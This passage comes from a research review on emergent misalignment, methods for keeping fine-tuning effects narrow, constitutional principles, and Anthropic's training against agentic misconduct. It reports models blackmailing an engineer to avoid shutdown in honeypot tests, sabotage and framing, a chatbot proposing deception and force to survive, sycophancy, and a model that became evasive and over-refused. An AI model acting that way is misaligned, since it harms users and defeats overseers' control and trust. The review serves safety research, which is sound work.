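The choice of dataset explained more of the variation (33%) than the choice of model (19%) or fault (8%). The rest came from particular combinations of model and dataset, and from noise. Datasets that caused one fault usually caused several. An AI auditor read each dataset and rated how consistently it pushed towards each of the sixteen faults. A dataset's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of faults that later emerged.

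That makes the spread partly predictable. One forecaster used these ratings, along with how often each fault emerges in general and how often the model shows it before fine-tuning. Given one case in which the fault emerged and one in which it didn't, the forecaster ranked the first higher about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the ratings, this fell to 74%. Leading AI models scored between 48% and 65% when asked directly for a forecast. The forecaster is better at identifying dangerous datasets than at predicting which models will develop faults from them.

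Using the forecasts to remove examples from ordinary chat data gave mixed results. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, filtering cut the average rise in faults from 2.1 to 0.9 percentage points, while removing the same number of examples at random raised it to 4.1. For GPT-4.1, random removal worked better than filtering. In long conversations with an AI auditor, filtering had no clear benefit over keeping all the data. Multiple-choice answers may therefore poorly predict what the models do in practice.

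### When the spread appears

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment mostly comes from training for too long. They fine-tuned separate copies of 12 open models, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, and counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version did significantly worse than its secure-code version. For example, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" by saying it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code version described a murder. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, were misaligned in both of two runs with different random seeds.

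The researchers saved copies of the models during training and looked for the last one without a significant gap. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, these copies had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. Five of the seven had learned at least 90%, and the lowest had learned 75%. Misalignment appeared late in learning the task, but this can be early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8 of 40, but not afterwards. The researchers had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

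Some of this success may be an artefact of the method. A gap that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and the researchers used the same test to choose the stopping point and to judge the result. A developer would need a second test to confirm that the chosen copy is safe.

Bad medical advice was much harder to contain. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning about 39% of the task, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. The test of conduct includes questions about harm and human safety, so it partly measured the behaviour the data had taught. Untruthfulness, which is further from medical advice, appeared later, and early stopping avoided it in four of six cases while keeping 90% of the performance. The choice of training data also matters more than the results on code suggest. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*,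 a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18–39% of the time after training on datasets of bad advice, compared with 6% after training on insecure code.

The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) are less encouraging about changing the training schedule. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi-4 models, broad conduct generally got worse as the training loss fell. They tried 29 learning schedules with one model and one dataset, and none combined an equal or lower loss with better broad conduct. The two studies may be compatible. A model can pass nearly every test of a skill while its loss on the training text is still falling, and the damage could come from that last stretch. If so, a developer training a model to be less sycophantic would do best to stop when the sycophancy test results level off, even if the loss is still falling.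 But sycophancy is close to honesty in general, so the side effects of this training might start early, as they did with medical advice.

### Whether good conduct spreads as far

Fine-tuning on good examples from one subject might improve a model's conduct everywhere, just as bad examples can damage it. OpenAI researchers took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 30 training steps using 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers was 0%. They report that data unrelated to the original bad examples can also reverse the misalignment. In the full paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they warn that light fine-tuning may not repair other kinds of misconduct.

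Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found an even faster recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then sharply reduced its misalignment with 40 examples of good advice. Further training on bad advice failed to misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and renewed training on bad advice did misalign the model. OpenAI's secure and insecure programs may differ less in length, so its result may not have the same problem, but its recovery with 120 examples is less convincing until someone repeats the test with length-matched data.

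In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) found that training on a narrow set of harmless examples only partly reversed the damage from narrow fine-tuning. They first trained Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, on 1,500 pictures of faces with racially stereotyped answers. An AI judge then scored the model's answers to unrelated questions about images from 0 (aligned) to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different narrow area lowered it to 40.8, compared with 50.4 when they steered the model's activations instead. They didn't try an equally large set of varied examples, which would have shown whether breadth helps.

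All three studies repaired a model that had behaved well until it was damaged shortly before, so a little good data may only have restored what it already knew. Improving a model that has never behaved well in some respect could be harder. Tests of emergent misalignment are unsuited to detecting such improvement, because an ordinary chat model already makes almost no errors on them. *Alignment Forecasting* can't show it either, since it counts only increases in misconduct beyond the drift seen after harmless training.

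A 2025 comparison by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues includes the most relevant test for sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The user was always right, so every example was correct and none showed sycophancy. The model became better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm users' wrong answers when it knew the right ones, even on questions about capital cities and medicine. The sycophancy was strongest in mathematics.

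The researchers then tried to prevent this with examples of the assistant rejecting wrong claims about capital cities, but these gave little protection in mathematics. Only examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from endorsing wrong answers on that topic. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that training a model to reject wrong claims in one narrow subject protects mainly that subject, while a habit of agreeing, learned in an equally narrow subject, spread further. The training data contained many more examples of agreement than of rejection, which may account for part of the difference.

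Fine-tuning on harmless data can also worsen an existing fault. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning this model on benign, human-written data made the problem worse. By contrast, OpenAI's rewards for good traits in a single domain improved behavior well beyond that domain, perhaps because they were part of a broad reinforcement learning run.

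### How much these experiments say about normal training

The post *Narrow finetuning is different* argues that models fine-tuned on one narrow dataset are poor stand-ins for models trained normally. When all the data concerns one subject, the loss places no constraint on behaviour elsewhere, so the model can develop strange behaviour that a varied dataset would have corrected. The subject also becomes unnaturally prominent. One of the post's authors had trained models on documents to make them believe false facts, and the models brought up those facts in only loosely related conversations. After training on a mixture of the same documents and general text, the models still believed the facts but seemed less preoccupied with them. The authors also suspect that behaviour learned through narrow fine-tuning is more fragile.

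The post concedes that companies do some narrow fine-tuning, for example when customers train OpenAI's models on their own data. A commenter added that every known training method except pretraining on web text is narrow to some degree. The objection matters most when a developer adds a few thousand targeted examples to a large general run. But a developer who trains a finished model on only a thousand sycophancy pairs is doing much the same thing as the researchers, apart from the quality of the examples.

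### Keeping a change narrow

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several ways to limit the spread. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives percentages averaged over the four datasets. The training is meant to produce bad behaviour within the trained subject, so a good method keeps the second column high and the other two low.

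| Method | Bad answers in the trained subject | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty on the training data | 19.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Persona vector | 22.8 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 34.6 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| 5% general data, random | 35.5 | 2.2 | 18.5 |
| 5% general data, selected | 36.3 | 1.0 | 13.4 |

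The KL penalty halved the target behaviour because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training data itself, where the model was supposed to change. It also stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which the usual signs had new meanings. The model got 30–38% of those problems right after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% after training with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew.

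Applying the penalty to other data avoids much of this problem, and it produced a model that gave bad medical advice but was not generally misaligned. In a comparison by Azarbal and colleagues, a simple KL penalty on about 300 examples of good conduct beat more elaborate methods. They still found a trade-off between the target and general conduct, although longer training reduced it. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that models trained with a weak penalty seemed only narrowly misaligned, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change in their weights. These models had still learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show. Training such a model further without the penalty may also bring the misalignment back.

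The evidence on mixing in good data conflicts. In the table, 5% of general data removed most of the misalignment without weakening performance on the target. But when Soligo, Turner and colleagues mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, the model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. They removed the misalignment only by diluting the bad advice to one part in twelve of good advice, and the model then gave the bad medical advice it was trained on less than 5% of the time. Azarbal and colleagues also found mixing insufficient unless they weighted the good data so heavily that performance on the target suffered.

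Variety in the training data may explain some of the disagreement. Kaczér and colleagues drew on harmless requests from a wide range of areas, and Azarbal and colleagues got better results from a more diverse safety dataset than from their original one. The best version in the table also kept only examples to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and it left out refusals, which had made the answers less coherent. This method requires training the misaligned models and scoring the whole pool of candidates, but a developer has to do this only once.

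The other two methods supply the bad trait during training so that the weights don't have to learn it. One adds an "evil" direction to the activations, and the other tells the model in its instructions that it is evil. Developers remove the addition before using the model. In the table, the added direction nearly eliminated misalignment, but it interfered with reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without it, and stayed at 66% or fell to 38% with it, depending on how strongly it was applied.

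The instruction, known as an inoculation prompt, did no such harm, but it worked much less well on the 7-billion-parameter model than on a 32-billion-parameter one. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that prompts resembling the instruction can bring the suppressed behaviour back. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* gives a possible reason. If every training example has the same instruction or formatting, the model may learn to behave that way only when it sees the same pattern. A test without the pattern would then make the change look better contained than it is. Similarly, if the training conversations for a sycophancy fix all use one template, the improvement could disappear when the template is absent.

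## One general principle against rules for specific traits

A developer can broaden a training set without changing the prompts by changing the rule that decides which of two responses is better. OpenAI's safe-completion experiment did something like this for refusals. Kundu, Bai and colleagues had already tried it at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), using models that are now long out of date. They tested whether a few sentences about the good of humanity could replace rules written against particular faults.

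The faults were things a chatbot might say about itself: that it wants power, wants to preserve or copy itself, likes taking risks, or has an identity of its own. For example, when asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, a model trained only to be helpful suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

### How a written principle becomes a reward

Constitutional AI replaces human judgements of harm with an AI model's judgements, guided by written principles. Kundu and colleagues used it as follows:

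1. A language model writes questions that might bring out the fault, such as whether it would copy itself if it could.
2. A chat model writes two responses to each question.
3. Another model, the feedback model, reads the question, one principle and the two responses, labelled A and B, and chooses between them.
4. A preference model learns to predict these choices and then supplies the reward for training a chat model, as in RLHF.

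The feedback model was a pretrained model with 175 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, which saw a few worked examples first. Its choice is a pair of probabilities, $p_A$ and $p_B$, for the two labels. The training target is $t=p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, and the preference model, which gives the responses scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, minimises

$$-t\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-t)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.2, the target is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when A scores about 1.1 points more than B. A less certain judgement produces a smaller gap.

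For each question, the researchers drew one principle at random from a short list, because earlier work had found that mixing principles made preference models more robust. But the principles can conflict. One of the four rules on self-identity favours belief in the continuity of identity, while another favours responses that avoid implying a persistent identity. If the feedback model chose A with probability 0.9 under one rule and 0.1 under the other, the average target for such pairs would be 0.5, and the preference model would learn nothing from them. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog makes the general point that the training signal becomes mixed when principles conflict and nothing settles the conflict.

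### Three preference models

| Preference model | Prompts | Principles behind the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 98,777 on the five traits | Four for each trait |
| Special | The same prompts and responses | Nine on the good of humanity |
| General | 97,706 on a wider range of traits | The same nine |

In the main comparison, the trait, special and general models all had 175 billion parameters, and the same small chat model wrote all the responses. The trait and special models differ only in the criterion, while the special and general models differ only in the prompts and the responses to them. This makes the comparison an unusually fair test of breadth in both the criterion and the prompts.

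The nine principles are less general than "do what's best for humanity", though. Several concern which response puts humanity ahead of the AI's own interests, or which poses less of a threat to the human race, and these come close to describing the five traits. The wider prompts are also close to those traits. A language model invented new traits from examples of the original five and then wrote questions about them, such as whether the assistant would prefer to be less bored. A principle about humanity might have worked less well on questions about cooking and coding.

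### What the preference models learned

The main test used nine datasets covering the five traits and closely related ones, such as wanting to keep one's options open. A typical question was whether the assistant would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. The preference model passed if it scored "No" above "Yes", so guessing would give about 50%.

The special and general models did reasonably well on all nine datasets and nearly matched the trait model on some, though they were slightly worse on average. They were weakest on self-identity, where they preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's sense of identity is only loosely connected to the good of humanity. If that is right, the same weakness should appear wherever a rule reflects a developer's choice more than an ethical judgement. How warmly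 an assistant should praise a mediocre poem may be such a case, but the five traits did not include sycophancy.

The trait model also transferred to 14 further datasets, covering traits from a desire for wealth to psychopathy, where it identified the bad answers with what the researchers call reasonable success. The two models trained on the good of humanity also handled most of these traits, but did poorly on neuroticism.

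Ordinary harmlessness was a harder test for the trait model. The researchers used 500 pairs of responses for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the more harmless one. The trait model beat a preference model trained only on helpfulness, but did clearly worse than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. Larger trait models also became less accurate on this test as they got better at spotting the traits, which looks like a side effect of narrow training. The special model did better than the trait model with the same prompts and responses, so the difference must come from the criterion. The general model did better still, and even beat the model trained on human judgements of harm. Broadening the criterion and the training data thus both improved accuracy on ordinary harmlessness, but made the models slightly less accurate on the targeted traits.

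These results depended on model size. Kundu and colleagues trained preference models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on the same data. The 52-billion-parameter trait model could recognise some simpler traits, such as a desire for power, but performance on the rest improved sharply between 52 and 175 billion parameters. The general principle was effective against the traits only at the largest size, although smaller models trained on it were fairly good at judging ordinary harm.

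Trait models also learned more from response pairs written by a chat model with 6.4 billion parameters than from pairs written by one with 175 billion. A small model's two answers may differ in meaning, but a large model's differ mostly in wording, so the labels on its pairs track wording. Raising the randomness of the large model's answers didn't help. Near-identical pairs also cause problems for DPO because of its loss function, whereas the problem here is probably the labels.

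### Training a chat model on the general principle

Kundu and colleagues then trained three chat models by reinforcement learning, from the same starting point and on the same prompts. The first used the general preference model as its reward. The second used a version of that model also trained on 97,706 human judgements of helpfulness. The third used ordinary Constitutional AI, with the same helpfulness data and a longer list of principles about conventional harms.

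On 65 questions about the five traits, both models trained on the good-of-humanity principle expressed much less desire for power or survival than the ordinary model. Crowdworkers found the version with helpfulness data about as helpful as the ordinary model and nearly as harmless. Its harmlessness is good evidence of transfer, because its reward had never included examples of conventional harm.

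This comparison is weaker evidence about the choice of principles, because the ordinary model's reward came from different prompts and from a larger model's responses. In the earlier test, responses from the larger model had produced worse trait preference models. The ordinary model's harmlessness principles also weren't aimed at the five traits. Nobody in the study trained a chat model against the trait preference model, so it is unclear whether the small differences between preference models would have persisted after reinforcement learning.

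The model trained without the helpfulness data became evasive after about 250 steps. During training, the researchers asked it to choose between immortality and limitless power. At the start it chose immortality. After 250 steps it said it had no desires and could not answer. After 500 it advised talking to family or a mental health professional and listed support services. Kundu and colleagues attribute this to the missing helpfulness data, which seems plausible because the version trained with that data did not become evasive.

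Whether this counts as a failure depends on the measure. An automatic harmfulness score ranked the evasive model as the safest of the three. But crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion when both responses were harmless, rated it less harmless as training went on. As with refusal training, a developer who measured only harm would have continued it.

Even the helpful version changed in ways that nobody had asked for. When asked whether it would say that we should welcome immigrants, it answered that an AI system should not express opinions on such issues. It was similarly neutral about religion, ethics and most other subjects. None of the nine principles mentions political opinions, although some developers would welcome this neutrality. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained on a general principle can seem robustly harmless and still fail in unpredictable ways.

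### Who decides what is good for humanity

Kundu and colleagues conclude that general principles can partly replace long lists of rules, while specific principles give finer control over particular harms. Their results support this, but the evidence for finer control comes mainly from the results on self-identity and a small average advantage on tests close to the training data.

The tests also mostly measure what models say about themselves. A chatbot that denies wanting power might still take it if it were running a company's computers. The researchers don't assume that the models have desires, and they say it remains to be shown that stopping models from expressing desires makes them reliably safer.

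They themselves raise the more basic objection that a short principle leaves its interpretation to the AI. The feedback model's idea of what is good for humanity depends in some complicated way on its pretraining data, and probably varies by language and era. People can read and dispute four rules about power, but they can't inspect a network's idea of human welfare in the same way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges and training data to precedent. Judges turn to values such as justice when existing rules don't settle a case, and on this analogy a model with only a general principle is in that position almost all the time.

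Specific rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. Under one of the self-identity rules, the feedback model chooses the response most consistent with the views of the philosopher Derek Parfit, which still leaves much to the model's interpretation.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, although they put the rules in a prompt and did no training. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether instructions, many of them for robots, violated a set of rules. Its verdicts matched human judgements 86.4% of the time with nine short principles from Anthropic, and 87.7% of the time with the best machine-written rules, which are as long as a short novel. The researchers then told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still follow its rules strictly. Agreement fell to 69.8%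 with the short principles and only to 80.9% with the long rules.

A short principle works nearly as well as long rules if the feedback model interpreting it has good values, and much worse if it doesn't. Longer lists aren't always better, since one machine-written list of 32 rules did worse than the nine principles in both conditions. Depending on the feedback model's values may be tolerable for a developer correcting one fault in an otherwise decent model, but it is more worrying if the feedback model shares that fault.

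### Later tests

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied how to select principles. Llama-3-8B chose between pairs of responses under each of 185 principles, and its choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average. Very general instructions did best on the helpfulness data, where telling the model to choose the better answer produced 68.5% agreement. Rules against giving medical or financial advice did little better than chance overall, presumably because most conversations have nothing to do with either.

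The researchers shortened a list by finding principles that usually lead to the same choice of response and removing the redundant ones. This reduced 58 principles from an Anthropic constitution to 15. They then fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each list.

| Test | Before | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
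| Handling misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Over-refusal (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |

With only one model per list, the differences in results could be noise, but there is no sign that the missing 43 principles were needed.

The trained models followed some principles much better than others. A judge given the rule about caution with medical advice preferred their responses to the original model's about 62% of the time. Under a principle about putting humanity first, it did so only about 25% of the time. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals, but the trained models also did badly on friendliness, which is hardly abstract. Training on harmlessness data may instead have made the models more cautious, which helps under rules about what to avoid and hurts under others. Both lists mixed specific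 and general principles, so the study doesn't show which kind is better to train on.

Research on answer quality gives mixed results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, using checklists to score the answers. A generic checklist produced a worse model than checklists written for each question. *ARES* (2026) repeated the comparison across ten subject areas, with the same data and training method. The model trained with the generic checklist averaged 51.8 on seven benchmarks, and the one trained with specific checklists averaged 52.7. The difference came entirely from one benchmark, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions about things like format and length. On the other six, the model trained with the generic checklist was ahead by half a point on average.

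Specific rules are clearly useful for labelling borderline cases. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment of more than 300 lines, in which each rule settles some case the others leave open. Developers can also derive such detail from a general principle's mistakes. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a procedure for showing a language model the comparisons a principle gets wrong and asking it for a more precise version that keeps the correct judgements.

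None of these studies repeats the original comparison between the trait and special models, so whether its result holds for newer models remains open. The size threshold probably doesn't apply to them. In *ARES*, a generic checklist did almost as well as specific ones with a 32-billion-parameter judge, and today's leading models are far more capable than anything Anthropic had in 2023. Developers also haven't settled on one kind of principle. OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave contains both background values and explicit rules, according to the company's *our approach to the model spec*.

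## Developers' comparisons: training on the failing scenario or on principles

Kundu and colleagues compared kinds of principle in 2023, mostly by testing what chatbots said about power and survival. Two years later, Anthropic's models could read a company's email and act on it, and in staged tests some blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained against this, first with scenarios close to the ones the models had failed, then with material that taught the reasons for good conduct in quite different situations.

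### The fault and its likely cause

The tests are honeypot evaluations, staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. In one version, the model has instructions to serve American interests and access to an email account. The emails show that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model with the approval of the company's leadership. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. Models that did so often wrote that this might count as blackmail, but put their assigned goal first. Two other tests let the model sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

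Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this conduct. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have spread from other training, such as coding. The safety training might also have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers.

Anthropic favours the explanation that its safety training left a gap. Nearly all of its safety data at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it wasn't enough for agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools on their own. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Some of its good conduct seems to have been tied to the Claude character, though it still misbehaved fairly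 often under that name.

A weaker piece of the developers' evidence is that misconduct fell during reinforcement learning even in a model that had received no special treatment, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning caused the misconduct. But the run used only environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about what training on coding or other skills might do.

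### Ten thousand examples of resisting temptation

The researchers first tried training on scenarios similar in structure to the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and an unethical way to reach it. For example, the model might be able to sabotage a rival AI that was about to replace it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which a second model confirmed that the assistant had not taken the unethical option, and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

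Every training transcript showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test, yet misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's own preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good conduct in such situations.

The developers then kept the same kind of scenario but changed how they generated the responses. They added a system prompt instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and within the rules, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They removed this instruction before training the model on the resulting responses. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such data.

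Two of the published transcripts show the difference. In one, written without the instruction, the model is assigned to assess damage to a fishing boat and could sabotage a competing diagnostic system. It spends most of its answer on the competitor's safety record and rejects sabotage in a sentence or two. In the other, written with the instruction, the model could falsify performance figures to save its position. It calls this falsification, points out that the measure used to judge it is unfair, and decides to finish its assigned work and raise the problem through proper channels.

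The comparison is fairly clean because the kind of prompt and the training method stayed the same. The researchers got similar results when they cut each dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gain. They attribute it to the reasoning in the responses, but the instruction also told the model what to value and may have changed which actions it took in place of misbehaving. Training on responses with the same actions but no explanations would separate these effects.

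### Advice to someone else

In the next dataset, the user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading some form of oversight. Claude had no tools and no stake in the outcome.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10% of the network, while attacks now move faster than staff can respond. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. It asks what went wrong in an earlier automatic response that cut off 47,000 customers. It then suggests letting the system take easily reversible steps immediately and keeping human approval for the serious ones.

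The procedure for making this dataset had six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Generate a response under an instruction that encourages agreement with the constitution.
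6. Show Claude the whole exchange and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section better.

Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misconduct as much as training on 85 million tokens of the best honeypot data. The table summarizes the main results.

| Who faces the dilemma | How the responses were made | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| (No added training) | | 22% |
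| The model | Filtered for good conduct, 30M tokens | 15% |
| The model | Written under the added instruction and filtered, 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The model | The same method, 85M tokens | about 1% |
| The user | Written under an instruction, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| The user | Written under an instruction and rewritten, 3M tokens | about 1% |

The model trained on the advice dataset also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misconduct. It scored better than models trained on either the small or the large honeypot set. The researchers conclude that training on honeypots suppressed the measured fault without improving conduct much elsewhere.

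The result doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Without the final rewrite, the advice data left misconduct at 19%, close to its starting rate and higher than with the crudest honeypot data, so changing who faced the dilemma did very little by itself. (Leaving out the fourth step, which improves the prompts, raised misconduct only to 2%, within the margin of error.) The successful dataset differed from the honeypot sets in its prompts, its reasoning and the care that went into each response. The table has no row for honeypot responses that Claude had rewritten with the constitution in view. If such data did as well on the broader assessment, the rewriting would explain the advantage. If it removed only the honeypot failures, the case for different prompts would be much stronger.

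The amount of data and the use of a more capable model probably don't explain the advice set's better results. The set was much smaller, and Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the data itself, because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the fault. In the experiment by Blank and colleagues, by contrast, answers from a more capable model had made a large difference. Sonnet 4 improved so much by imitating its own edited answers that it seems to have already had most of the relevant judgement but not used it when it acted as an agent.

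### The same choice in released models

Anthropic used the synthetic honeypots to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods and without the honeypots.

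The pattern matches the experiments, but it's weaker evidence because these models differ in size and in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues mention ordinary improvements to data, training environments and rewards over the same period. The comparison shows that a model can misbehave often elsewhere even when its misconduct rate on the targeted test is near zero, but it can't establish how much of the difference between models came from teaching principles.

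The developers think it sensible to train directly on the failing cases when a problem is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. They treat blackmail differently because they consider it a symptom of a wider problem. A developer often won't know in advance whether a new fault is narrow or a symptom. Sycophancy could be either, since giving in to "Are you sure?" may be a fairly specific habit, while telling users what they want to hear in every form is a broader one. One way to find out is to apply the targeted fix and then test behavior that the training data didn't cover. If only the trained case improves and related failures remain common, the fault was probably a symptom.

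### Tools that the model never needed

Adding variety to the training environments also helped, even when it looked irrelevant to the task. Anthropic's ordinary harmlessness environments covered many topics, but most contained just a harmful request or a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user's message unchanged, added definitions of tools the model could call, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described situations where helping with the harmful request was supposedly acceptable. The conversations still weren't agentic, because the tools were never useful and a human user was always present.

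They then ran reinforcement learning on several mixtures, starting from Sonnet 4's base model after some supervised training. Models trained on mixtures that included the altered environments improved faster on the honeypot tests, by a small but statistically significant margin.

A model trained only on plain chats may learn to be careful only in plain chats, so that a list of tools signals a different situation, where the training seems not to apply. If so, adding such lists to the safety data breaks that connection with almost no effort. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, and either change could explain the improvement. The new system prompts also made some requests harder to judge, which might teach more than an easy refusal does. Still, the harmful requests stayed the same, so the improvement came from the setting around them. Chua and colleagues found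 something similar for sycophancy when they varied only the wording of a suggested answer.

### Documents about good conduct

The most indirect method, synthetic document fine-tuning, uses no examples of the assistant answering anyone. A language model writes many documents like those in pretraining data, and a base model trains on them before it learns to chat. Kutasov and colleagues used this method to change how the model predicts an AI will behave.

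For their first experiment, the researchers generated 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave as Claude's constitution recommends. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other scenarios used for testing. They then gave the same brief chat training to a model trained on the stories and one that wasn't, and the model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

A larger collection discussed the constitution. Claude listed about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress, and drafted and revised documents for each. Some documents were critical of the constitution or neutral about it, but none was allowed to show Claude behaving badly. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web material or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might write about a national constitution.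 The collection grew to more than 300 million tokens, and misconduct was still falling at the largest size tried.

Training on a large set of documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advice data reduced it to 1%, but this doesn't show that documents work less well than advice, because the two experiments used different sets of tests and different starting models. The document experiment started with a base model that had a little general chat training and a blackmail rate of 65%, while the advice experiment started with a finished product that had a rate of 22%.

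When the researchers added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents, misconduct fell further, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Many of the stories described an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation, and narrated how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. The researchers believe this emphasis on mental health matters, but they concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked, since they didn't compare the two.

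The researchers compared documents with chat by turning each document into a question and an answer containing the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, but they were only slightly better on open questions about values. The researchers think documents worked better because a model learns facts from documents throughout pretraining, whereas new facts in chat form may also teach it that the assistant makes things up.

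A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. Across the experimental models, those that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the content had some effect on conduct. However, the models had trained on different amounts of material, and more of it could have improved recall and conduct separately. The models' answers about Claude's beliefs also differed from their answers about their own. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so training had not fully led the model to take on the character it described.

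### Whether the effect of documents lasts

Training on documents comes early, so Kutasov and colleagues tested whether its effect survives the much other training that follows. They prepared four versions of a small, Haiku-class model. One had only general supervised training. Each of the other three was trained on constitutional documents and then on the same general data, high-quality examples of harmless conduct, or answers about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and the researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

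They chose environments aimed at harmlessness, though, because these were the most likely to reduce misconduct. This made the test a favourable one, since much of a modern model's reinforcement learning rewards correct code and mathematics, and that training could weaken an effect that safety training preserves.

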